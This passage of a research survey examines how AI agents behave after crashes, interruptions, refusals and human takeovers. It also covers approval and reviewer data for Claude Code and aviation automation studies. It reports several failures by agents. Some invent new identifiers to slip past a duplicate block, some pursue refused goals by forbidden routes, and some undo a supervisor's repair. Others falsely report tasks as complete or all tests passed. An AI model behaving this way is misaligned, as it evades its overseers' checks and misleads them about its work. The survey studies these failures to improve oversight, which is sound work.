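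A supervisor is unlikely to learn of a duplicate from the agent. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate.

### Harm that keys cannot prevent

Limbo's faults are artificial. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) instead examines failures that agents caused themselves in recorded runs of AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps. The agents write blocks of code that each make several changes. If a block fails halfway, some changes have already taken effect, and the agent rewrites the code and continues. No person intervenes in these runs, but the agent has the same problem as after a restart.

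Of 143 such failures whose outcome could be determined, 30 led to a harmful recovery, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. After correcting for how the sample was drawn, the rate is about 25%, with an interval from 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 were duplicates. In four, the agent destroyed something, for example by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier. In six, it did something new and wrong, such as ordering a different product. Most of the runs come from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o or from a single small one, gpt-oss-20b, so the rate is poor evidence about the strongest current models.

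An idempotency key does nothing about a wrong order that the agent places only once. It stops a duplicate only if the repeated action carries the same key as the original. In a pilot with 17 failures, Trofimov and Novikov had the model label each action with an identifier and blocked repeats. Harmful recoveries fell only from six to five, and rose to seven when the software also refused unlabeled actions. The model kept giving repeated actions new identifiers. In a further version, the software set the identifiers for completed actions and reported a conflict three times. Each time, the model made up a new identifier to avoid the conflict, much as an agent that is denied permission might try another way to do the same thing.

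They also calculated what would have happened if the software had derived the identifier from the content of each call. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. In 30 runs, it would also have matched actions that the task required, because an agent may have a good reason to add the same product to a cart again. A shop with such a rule might refuse a second 700-dollar refund to a customer who had returned two identical sofas.

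### Weighing the repairs

The best-supported repair is a key that the harness creates when the person approves an action, saves before the first attempt and attaches to every retry. Each approval has its own key, so two separately approved sofa purchases get different keys, while a reworded request under the same approval keeps its original key. The key would also stop the payment service from paying 16 times when 16 processes use the same approval. But each process would still continue the run and might send the customer a separate email.

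Khan's repair lets only one process continue. Before running the approved step, a process must claim the approval in the shared database, which accepts one claim per pause. The other processes get an error and run nothing. An earlier version failed because it made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, which happens while the step is already running, so the losing process got its error after it had paid. In the final version, the process makes the claim when it loads the paused run, and the action happened once in every test on both databases. However, a program that only displays a paused run also takes the claim unless it marks the request as an inspection, so Khan left the feature off by default.

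Checking before a retry is worthwhile where a service accepts no keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports substantially fewer duplicates when the software checks the outside system before allowing a retry. Li's results are more mixed. A similar safeguard, which also attached keys where it could, increased the share of runs in which the weakest of four models did every action exactly once from 59% to 76%. But the check couldn't detect requests that were still on their way, and the safeguard made GPT-6 Sol less cautious about them. Told that the software would check, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator in 3% of runs with delayed requests instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

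Waiting works if the delay is short and known. When requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per task. Keys that the software attached gave the right result in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half per task.

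Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and using a model to compare each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the software returns the old result; otherwise, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. This could recognize a reworded refund call that a computed key would miss, but they hadn't built it, and the model's comparison could be wrong. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes recording every model output and tool response, so that a restarted run replays the recorded request instead of generating a new one.

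Some existing software for long-running business processes already works in a similar way. Khan tested one such product, DBOS, on the refund pattern of an action, a human decision and a crash, and it passed every test. Answering a pause took 2.9 to 5 times as long as in LangGraph, and DBOS can't control an outside payment service either, so the payment still needs a key. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that each agent recovery system it compares still has to reconcile its records with actions that have already reached outside services.

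If the payment service accepts no keys, the shop can treat an unknown outcome as an exception. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design that blocks automatic repeats after an unknown outcome until the system has enough evidence of what happened. In Limbo, when a service gave them no way to check what had happened, the strongest models asked the human operator for help unprompted in 87% of runs and caused duplicates in 13%. The duplicate rate was 28% to 31% for services whose records they could read. However, Li's simulated operator could see what had happened to each request. A supervisor who checks only the customer's account at 12:05 sees the same missing refund as the agent, so she should ask the payment provider whether the original request can still go through before she approves another.

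## Experiments on models: what agents do after an interruption or a refusal

Even if the harness resumes a run without repeating a payment or losing work, the model still has to choose the next step. In 2026 several research groups deliberately interrupted agents or refused their actions and recorded what the agents did next.

### A change of request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the mildest interventions, a new message from the user. Its test set, InterruptBench, was released in April and contains 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as an online shop, a forum and a map. The researchers split each user request into an opening instruction and a later message that could add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. A language model wrote both parts, and the researchers checked by hand that an agent needed the later message to solve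 the task correctly.

The agent first carried out the opening request to the end. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. If the original run had ten actions, the message arrived after the sixth. They measured success by counting the tasks the agent had completed within one action of the message, within two, and so on up to 30.

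All six models date from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, completed about 50% of the tasks with an added requirement within ten actions of the message, and about 55% within thirty. The other models also gained little after the tenth action, so an agent that has not adapted by then rarely does so later. For added requirements, these were the final counts out of 165 tasks:

| Model | Completed without the message | Completed with the message | Completed only without it |
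|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

The "without" column shows how agents scored when they never got the user's later message but the researchers still judged their results against the full request. Suppose a user asks for the best-rated desk lamp and later adds that it must cost less than 50 dollars. An agent that never learns about the limit will sometimes pick a lamp under 50 dollars anyway. The column is therefore a lower bound, and any agent that handles the message sensibly should do better. This score was close to zero for most models when the user corrected the request. It was much higher when the user withdrew a detail, and in those cases the message mainly helped agents finish sooner.

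The lower bound doesn't show how many tasks the same model would have solved if the user had stated everything at the start. Opus 4.5 failed 74 of the 165 tasks even with the message. Some of those failures must come from ordinary difficulty with websites, and the comparison can't separate them from failures to take in the change.

In a few cases the message did harm. Mistral Large 3 failed five of the 14 tasks it would have completed without the message. These numbers are small enough that the failures could be due to chance, but some models took many more actions when they failed. In Sonnet 4.5's four failures, the interrupted run took almost 22 more actions on average than the uninterrupted one.

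An agent can read a message and still act on outdated information. In one example, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, and the agent enters a starting point on a map site and requests a route. The user then gives a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old address in the "From" field and reports the times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edits the field and requests the route again before it answers. The model's input included the correction in both runs, but the website would keep the old address unless the agent changed it.

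Zou and colleagues also spread the request over three messages. Opus 4.5 completed 42% of the tasks after the third message. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. The paper describes this as a failure to integrate later updates, but the difference is a single task.

### Going back to suspended work

In *PREEMPTIVE INSTRUCTION FOLLOWING WITH RESUMPTION*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied in October how simulated agents that navigate through buildings put a task aside and return to it. The agent works through a list of things to find. Partway through, it gets a more urgent list, finishes the item it is on, completes the urgent list and returns to the first list. It then has to look for the next goal from wherever it finished the urgent list.

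With one interruption, the agents reached the first goal after their return in 3% to 61% of cases, depending on the navigation system and the set of tasks. The return doesn't seem to have been the hard part, since the strongest existing system, MTU3D, did at least as well on these goals as on all goals combined: 23% against 23% in one set of tasks, 56% against 50% in another, and 61% against 53% in the third. Success also didn't fall steadily when one interruption interrupted another. However, the published comparison has no uninterrupted runs of the same lists, so it can't show how much an interruption lowers success.

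When the agent returns to the first list, the simulator repeats the next instruction, so the agent has to find the goal again but doesn't have to remember that it had unfinished work. A harness could do the same by storing the remaining steps and adding the next one to the model's input.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents go back to unfinished work on their own. Five commercial voice agents had to read aloud a report of five items. A simulated user interrupted, either by asking the agent to wait and coming back later or by asking a question. The agents' instructions told them to resume unfinished reports after an interruption. Each agent had 20 conversations with each kind of interruption.

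| Voice agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items left out after a pause | Items left out after a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |
| Average | 74% | 49% | 27% | 51% |

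Every agent answered the question, but all of them resumed the task less often after a question than after a pause. He and colleagues suggest that a pause signals that the user still wants the task finished, whereas a question gives the agent a second goal that can displace the first. This matters for exception-based control because many interventions are questions or lead to them. If a supervisor asks the refund agent why it wants to pay 640 dollars, the agent may explain itself well and then fail to answer the customer.

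Gemini 3.8 Live usually resumed but still left out 43% of the items after a pause. One cause, according to He and colleagues, is that a voice agent sends audio faster than the user hears it. An agent that treats everything it has sent as heard will skip the part that the interruption cut off. A text agent could make the same mistake by treating an email as sent when a supervisor had stopped it.

New requests displaced old ones in other conversations as well. When users asked for five things and changed nothing, the agents delivered all the results in 80% of conversations. When users added a sixth request while the agents were working, that share fell to 59%, although the agents reported the new result in at least 75% of conversations. Six results are harder to deliver than five, so adding a request midway explains only part of the drop.

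The tests used simulated users, two AI models did much of the scoring, and differences between the companies' interfaces affect the results. The gap between pauses and questions is more reliable than the ranking of the agents, because it appears within each product.

### Refusals with and without a reason

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two denial messages. Its software checks each tool call of a simulated customer-service agent against written rules for a shop, an airline and a phone company. In one version, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule applied and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, each went through 278 conversations per version.

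| | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An action counts as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement, such as looking up the customer first, and then repeated the call successfully. Chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 2% of the time. The recovery rates look low partly because many denied actions should never go ahead. For example, no explanation makes it right to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The 9.1% recovery rate covers all denied actions, so the rate among those the agent could have corrected is higher.

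The explanation had a less certain effect on task completion. Without checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Including the rule and hint appears to recover about half of the drop caused by enforcement, but the two-point difference between the messages could easily be chance. The largest model recovered ten denied actions with explanations and three without, yet it completed fewer tasks with explanations. In 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, the run with explanations never received a denial, so the explanations did not cause most of those failures.

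Explaining a denial could show an agent where a rule's limits are and so help it get around the rule. Sankar and colleagues had a model judge whether the calls that ran broke the companies' policies. It flagged 6.5% of conversations with explained denials and 5.6% with bare denials, a difference well within chance. This is only weak evidence that explanations don't help agents get around rules, because the judge made mistakes and was one of the models under test.

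Sankar and colleagues also tried a third response to a bad call, which was to correct it, much as the supervisor changed 640 dollars to 600. After the experiment, their software searched for a small change that would make each denied call acceptable. Among 252 denials caused by a wrong value, it found such a change for 88, typically within two thousandths of a second. In 64 of these, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections. Agents completed the task in 16 of the 22 cases where they had made the same correction themselves, and in 7 of the other 66. This suggests that correcting calls would help, but agents that found the correction themselves were probably already handling the conversation better.

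### Refusals that look like faults

Many refusals reach an agent as an ordinary error. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents from mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks under increasingly strict security settings. The strictest setting limited network access to an approved list of sites, made most system folders read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and a blocked download failed with an error code.

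Under these rules, about a third of the runs with complete records contained at least one blocked operation. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs blocked for lacking an administrator right averaged 1.4 such denials. One command can make several network requests, so the network figure overstates how often a model decided to try again. The repeated denials still suggest persistence, which is reasonable because a model can't tell from an error code whether the network is faulty or off limits.

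The agents almost never gave up. On the 82 tasks that the researchers had shown to be solvable under the strictest rules, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. When the researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest rules, the median cost was about three times as high as without restrictions. The increase came almost entirely from the agent building workarounds, for example by compiling a tool it could not download.

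Those workarounds were legitimate, because the operating system enforced the limits and the researchers wanted to know whether an agent could find an allowed route to the goal. The remaining seven tasks had no allowed route. An agent that recognised this and told the user would have done the right thing, but the benchmark would have scored it as a failure. Training agents on such a score would teach them to keep trying.

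### Forbidden routes

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), published in November by an independent researcher, examined coding agents that could reach their goal by a route they weren't supposed to use. The agents worked in small software projects with permission prompts switched off. A project might contain a service that refused a request and, next to it, an older route marked as not for use. A filter with no model in it sat in front of the service and blocked and logged forbidden requests.

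The agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps behind the filter, and the filter blocked every attempt. All five requests came from the coding agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model. Without a filter, 4 of 60 runs crossed a boundary, two by OpenCode and two by Codex. Only one of the four kinds of test began with a refusal. The others tempted the agent with a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction or a planted software package. These figures therefore don't measure how often agents evade a refusal.

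Dhuri mainly asked whether a written page of rules in the project changes what agents do at a boundary. Three attempts without the page and two with it are too few to tell, and because of a mistake in the test script, most of the runs that could have answered the question took place behind the filter.

The study also recorded whether agents said that they had stopped or had asked for help, as a supervisor would want after a refusal. Dhuri treats these messages as claims to check against the logs, and another result shows why. When given the page of rules, Codex reported in 11 of 36 steps that it had finished and that all tests passed, although fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests did. Codex's own tests had passed, but it had followed a rule calling for idempotency keys, which the task didn't require, so its report described a different job from the one the user asked for.

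In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models in staged continuations of real coding sessions. After one kind of refusal, each model pursued the blocked goal by unauthorised means in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. After another kind, an explicit written prohibition stopped two of the three models.

### Recovering from an error

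A refusal comes too late if the agent has already done something wrong. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, published in November, collected 129 such situations. They had ten models attempt simulated tasks in phone support, banking and everyday apps, and looked for mistakes that the models made on their own. In one example, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool reported success. The researchers saved the state immediately after each mistake and let different models continue from there, under four conditions:

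- No help: the model received only the history of the run.
- Notice: the model also learned that an earlier action had been an error.
- Location: the model also learned which action it was.
- Repair plan: the model also learned what the action had changed, a tested way to undo it if there was one, and when to involve the user.

To recover fully, the agent had to fix the error, leave everything else intact and complete the task. In conversations with a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error and follow the company's policy.

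| Help | Errors fixed, all 12 models | Full recoveries, all 12 models | Errors fixed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Full recoveries, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

The percentages include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. GPT-6.1 Sol's columns also leave out the everyday apps. But the same pattern appears when the researchers count only errors with a known fix. Even then, the best model fully recovered from only 54% of the phone, banking and scripted-request errors with a plan.

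Telling most models that something was wrong, or even where, made no difference. In phone support and banking, 11 of the 12 models fixed nothing without a plan. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, improved with each additional piece of information, fixing 24%, 29%, 37% and 42% of the errors. Without a plan, it also told the user about the error in 74% of its runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Stronger models may therefore need less detailed messages, though this is based on one run for each of 38 situations.

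Telling the user about an error and fixing it were separate abilities. With a plan, one of the smaller models admitted the error in 61% of its phone and banking runs but fixed none. Llama-3.3-70B fixed ten errors in its phone and banking runs but left the user's request unfinished each time. Agents could also finish a task without fixing the error. In the everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment.

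One control condition in the study resembles a takeover by a supervisor, because the harness itself corrected the error before the model continued. In 20 of 180 such runs, the model later undid the correction at least once. A person who repairs a case and hands it back therefore cannot assume that the repair will last, even if the agent makes no new mistake.

Most models in the study inherited a history that another model had produced, and they may treat that model's mistakes differently from their own. The repair plan also requires somebody to work out what went wrong and how to undo it, and a supervisor who knows that much could often make the repair herself.

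### Why the results cannot be pooled

These experiments all measure what happens after control returns to a model, but an average of their success rates would mean nothing.

| Study | What happens to the agent | What the agent then receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The user changes the request | A message with the change | Completing the changed task |
| Liu and colleagues | A more urgent list arrives | The next instruction of the old list | Reaching the next goal |
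| He and colleagues | The user interrupts a spoken report | A question, or word that the user is back | Taking up the report again |
| Sankar and colleagues | A rule blocks a call | A bare denial, or the rule and a hint | Meeting the requirement and repeating the call |
| Davidovich and colleagues | The system blocks an operation | An ordinary error | Completing the task by any allowed route |
| Dhuri | A forbidden route is within reach | Nothing, or a refusal | Leaving the route alone |
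| Dokme and colleagues | The run restarts after an error | One of four levels of help | Fixing the error and finishing the task |

Looking for an alternative after being blocked can raise an agent's score on one test and lower it on another. An agent that looks for a different source after a failed download does well in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, but one that looks for a different route after a refusal by Dhuri's service may be doing what that test is meant to catch. The scores also have different denominators. Sankar and colleagues count denied actions, some of which no agent should recover, while He and colleagues count conversations in which the agent should always resume.

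The studies also have few models in common. InterruptBench covers models from 2025, and the comparison of denial messages covers only Qwen models with at most 27 billion parameters. The evidence on systems from late 2026 comes from tests of GPT-6.1 Sol in *SecondChance*, the newest voice agents and Dhuri's coding agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5. None of those tests compared refusals with and without an explanation. A stronger model might need an explanation less because it can infer the reason for a denial, or it might use the explanation better, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with information about errors.

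### Which message has evidence behind it

A bare refusal blocks an action if software enforces it, but little evidence supports using one as a message to the model. In the one direct comparison, agents that received only a refusal made more blocked calls and recovered fewer actions.

The evidence better supports giving the agent a reason, provided the reason also tells it what to do next. Sankar and colleagues always sent the rule together with a hint, so their experiment can't show what the rule alone would achieve. In *SecondChance*, knowing what had gone wrong rarely helped until the message included a way to repair it. Both results suggest that the useful part of the message is the next permitted step. Claude Code's reviewer often returns only the name of the rule, which is somewhere between the two messages Sankar and colleagues compared. Nobody in these studies tested that kind of message,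 or the instruction not to work around a denial, which Codex adds to its message.

The evidence for describing the current state to the model after a takeover is indirect, although such a description seems the most obvious thing to include. In InterruptBench, Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks with the user's message and 22 without it, which shows that models can use new facts. The repair plan in *SecondChance* described what the faulty action had changed, but it also contained the fix, so either could explain the improvement.

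The best-supported message to the refund agent would therefore be something like "The 640-dollar payment did not run because the customer already has a 40-dollar credit. You may propose 600 dollars to the original card or ask the supervisor." If the supervisor has already paid the 600 dollars, the message should report the payment and give the next step, which is to write to the customer. To measure the effect of reporting the payment, a researcher would have to run the same case twice from the same checkpoint, giving the next step in both runs and reporting the payment in only one.

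## Experiments and usage data on the people who intervene

A harness's message to the model can only pass on what a person decided, however well it is worded. If the supervisor approves the 640-dollar refund without noticing last week's credit, the agent resumes with her mistake, as a robotaxi in Austin did after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Human-factors researchers have studied such decisions in cockpits and control rooms for decades, and the first large datasets on people who supervise AI agents appeared in 2026.

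### One dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its automated reviewer with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

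The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
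| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the software reviewer had both checked every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. This may not carry over to real work, where people know things about their project that could help them catch what the software misses, because the testers had no project of their own.

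Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompts were timed at random. If the late ones went mostly to testers who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the drop comes from differences between testers. Fatigue also can't explain why testers refused so few dangerous commands at the start.

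Anthropic published these results to justify a change to a product it sells. The test environment could also have made people careless, since a developer who would never delete her own company's database may not mind deleting a stranger's practice copy. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so it's hard to say whether the setting made them more or less careful overall.

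The study also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. How often the reviewer stops harmless work also matters. The closest figure in Anthropic's article comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but it doesn't show how many of those blocks were right. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for the setting alone to explain easily, and the claim that people click through most prompts probably holds for many developers at work.

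### What users approve and reject

Usage data from real sessions suggests the same, though less clearly. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The increase could mean that users pay less attention or that the agent proposes fewer bad commands. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows certain commands without a prompt, and 62% had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

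The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. People can judge a plan because it describes the whole approach in ordinary language and comes up once per task instead of dozens of times an hour. But users often reject a plan just because they want the task done differently, which is a matter of taste as much as safety, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

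### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

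Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison across all sessions depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind. Suppose they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more actions. Then 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, a slightly higher rate for auto mode. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

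Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and users who follow that advice will have more of their serious accidents in manual sessions, even if their reviewing helps. But the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, including minor harm that needs no access to a live system. The comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode halves the harm.

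### How supervision changes with experience

New users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of their sessions, according to a study that Anthropic published in February and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. The share exceeds 40% among experienced users, who reach that level after roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

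Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the overall work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action before it happens, so interruption is the only control they have left. More interruptions could therefore reflect good monitoring or more agents making mistakes. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stop the agent at the right moment, and an interruption can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

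Anthropic found a similar pattern among companies that build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be because complex tasks take more steps and because experienced users, who grant agents more independence, may bring more of the complex work.

Claude Code also pauses by itself to ask the user a question, and in the hardest work these pauses outnumber users' interruptions by more than two to one. Many interventions therefore begin when the agent judges that it needs one. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

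### Taking over a customer's chat

Alibaba has tested takeovers on real customers of its Chinese shopping site, Taobao. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a 17-day experiment with 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled simple, standardised requests, while they continued to answer other customers themselves. The other 345 answered every customer without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were simple enough for the agent.

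A monitoring program flagged chats in which the agent was likely to fail, and a supervisor could also step in on her own judgement. Whoever took over finished the chat, so the agent never got control back. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the quality of interventions but not about handbacks.

The agent started 11,069 chats. Wang and colleagues compared them with similar chats that workers without the agent had handled from start to finish:

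| What triggered the takeover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who returned with the same issue within 7 days | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program: request beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The program: frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| The supervisor's own judgement | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (borderline) | 0.52 lower |
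| No takeover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues state the lengths as differences in logarithms and read them as percentages, which gives 64.6% instead of 48% in the last row. The table shows the converted values.)

Workers took over 65% of the chats, and the program triggered about four in five of those takeovers. When the agent had reached the limit of its abilities (a technical takeover), the worker recovered the chat completely but needed some extra time. When the customer was already annoyed, the takeover went badly. Workers sent fewer messages in those chats, 8.9 on average against 10.0 after a technical takeover, and did less to find information and offer solutions.

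Wang and colleagues suggest learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe effort makes no difference. Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a bonus for quality on the chats that only people could handle, but Alibaba paid them by the number of chats for simple requests, so they had little financial reason to spend time on a customer who seemed lost.

Only the assignment of workers was random, so the overall comparison is more reliable than the rows of the table. Across all simple requests, chats were about 15% shorter with the agent and ratings were 0.41 points lower. The rows compare chats that turned out differently, and some customers who lost patience with the agent would have lost patience with a person too. Matching on the known characteristics of customers, workers and chats can't remove that difference, so the second row probably overstates the damage.

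The same problem affects the takeovers that supervisors initiated themselves, which came earlier in the chat and went better than those prompted by customer frustration. Wang and colleagues credit the timing, but supervisors may also have chosen chats they thought they could save. If timing is the cause, the program intervened too late, which is one side of the dilemma Dekker and Woods described. It waited for clear evidence of frustration, and by then the customer was hard to win back.

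The agent also led supervisors to switch away less often from the customers they served themselves, and those customers gave ratings 0.09 points higher. A company that moved its supervisors to full-time monitoring might catch frustration earlier, but it would lose this benefit and leave some people dealing only with annoyed customers all day. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, study co-author Lauren Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone in that job.

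### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers distinguish management by exception from management by consent, under which the automation may not act until the pilot explicitly agrees. In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about both approaches. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was less critical.

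People also make more mistakes with automation under two of those three conditions, so pilots were most willing to give up their veto when they were least able to monitor the machine. A developer who turns off permission prompts to meet a deadline makes a similar choice.

Asking for consent doesn't guarantee an informed decision either. In the experiment reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to air traffic control instructions. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

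Claude Code's users see mostly harmless prompts, so they can approve a rare bad one out of habit. That kind of habit doesn't explain the errors of Olson and Sarter's pilots, who met a conflict in every scenario and still missed many. Their misses were attributed to poor feedback from the displays and difficulty predicting what the system would do next. Reducing the number of prompts wouldn't fix either problem. In the refund example, suppose the agent asks to "refund 600 dollars and close the case", and closing the case also cancels a replacement desk already on its way. A supervisor who checks the amount carefully will still approve a mistake unless the prompt lists everything the action does.

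The experiment didn't include management by exception, so it can't show whether consent or exception is safer. It shows only that consent protects less than it appears to.

### Confusion after an override

In the survey, 78.2% of the pilots had at some point been surprised by their automation. Many also found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that more than 75% of the problems pilots described with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than flying by hand. It seems harder to correct a system that keeps running than to take over from it.

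When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, on the assumption that the aircraft will land from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the limits still apply, but pilots often don't notice that they are gone because they don't expect a small correction to remove other instructions. An AI agent could make the same mistake by dropping a supervisor's request to phone before delivery when she changes the delivery address on an order. After an edit, a system should therefore report which earlier instructions it no longer follows.

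The most severe confusion arises when a person believes they are in control but the machine is still acting. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. That autopilot didn't disconnect when pilots pushed against it, and they didn't work out what it was doing. The aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A takeover therefore has to stop the automation, or at least make clear what it is still doing. A person who edits files while a coding agent is still working on them faces a milder form of this conflict.

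Taking over can also reveal a hidden problem. Olson describes a China Airlines jumbo jet that lost power in an engine at high altitude. The autopilot held the wings level with more and more force, which the crew couldn't easily see. When they switched it off, they weren't ready for the force they needed, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

The crew lacked what researchers call situation awareness, meaning knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. Automation can reduce this awareness simply by doing the work. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson cites, pilots whose system loaded air traffic control instructions automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot, because they had lost track of their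 current altitude. Olson adds that automation can also improve awareness of the overall situation by freeing pilots from the details, so the effect depends on how they use the spare attention.

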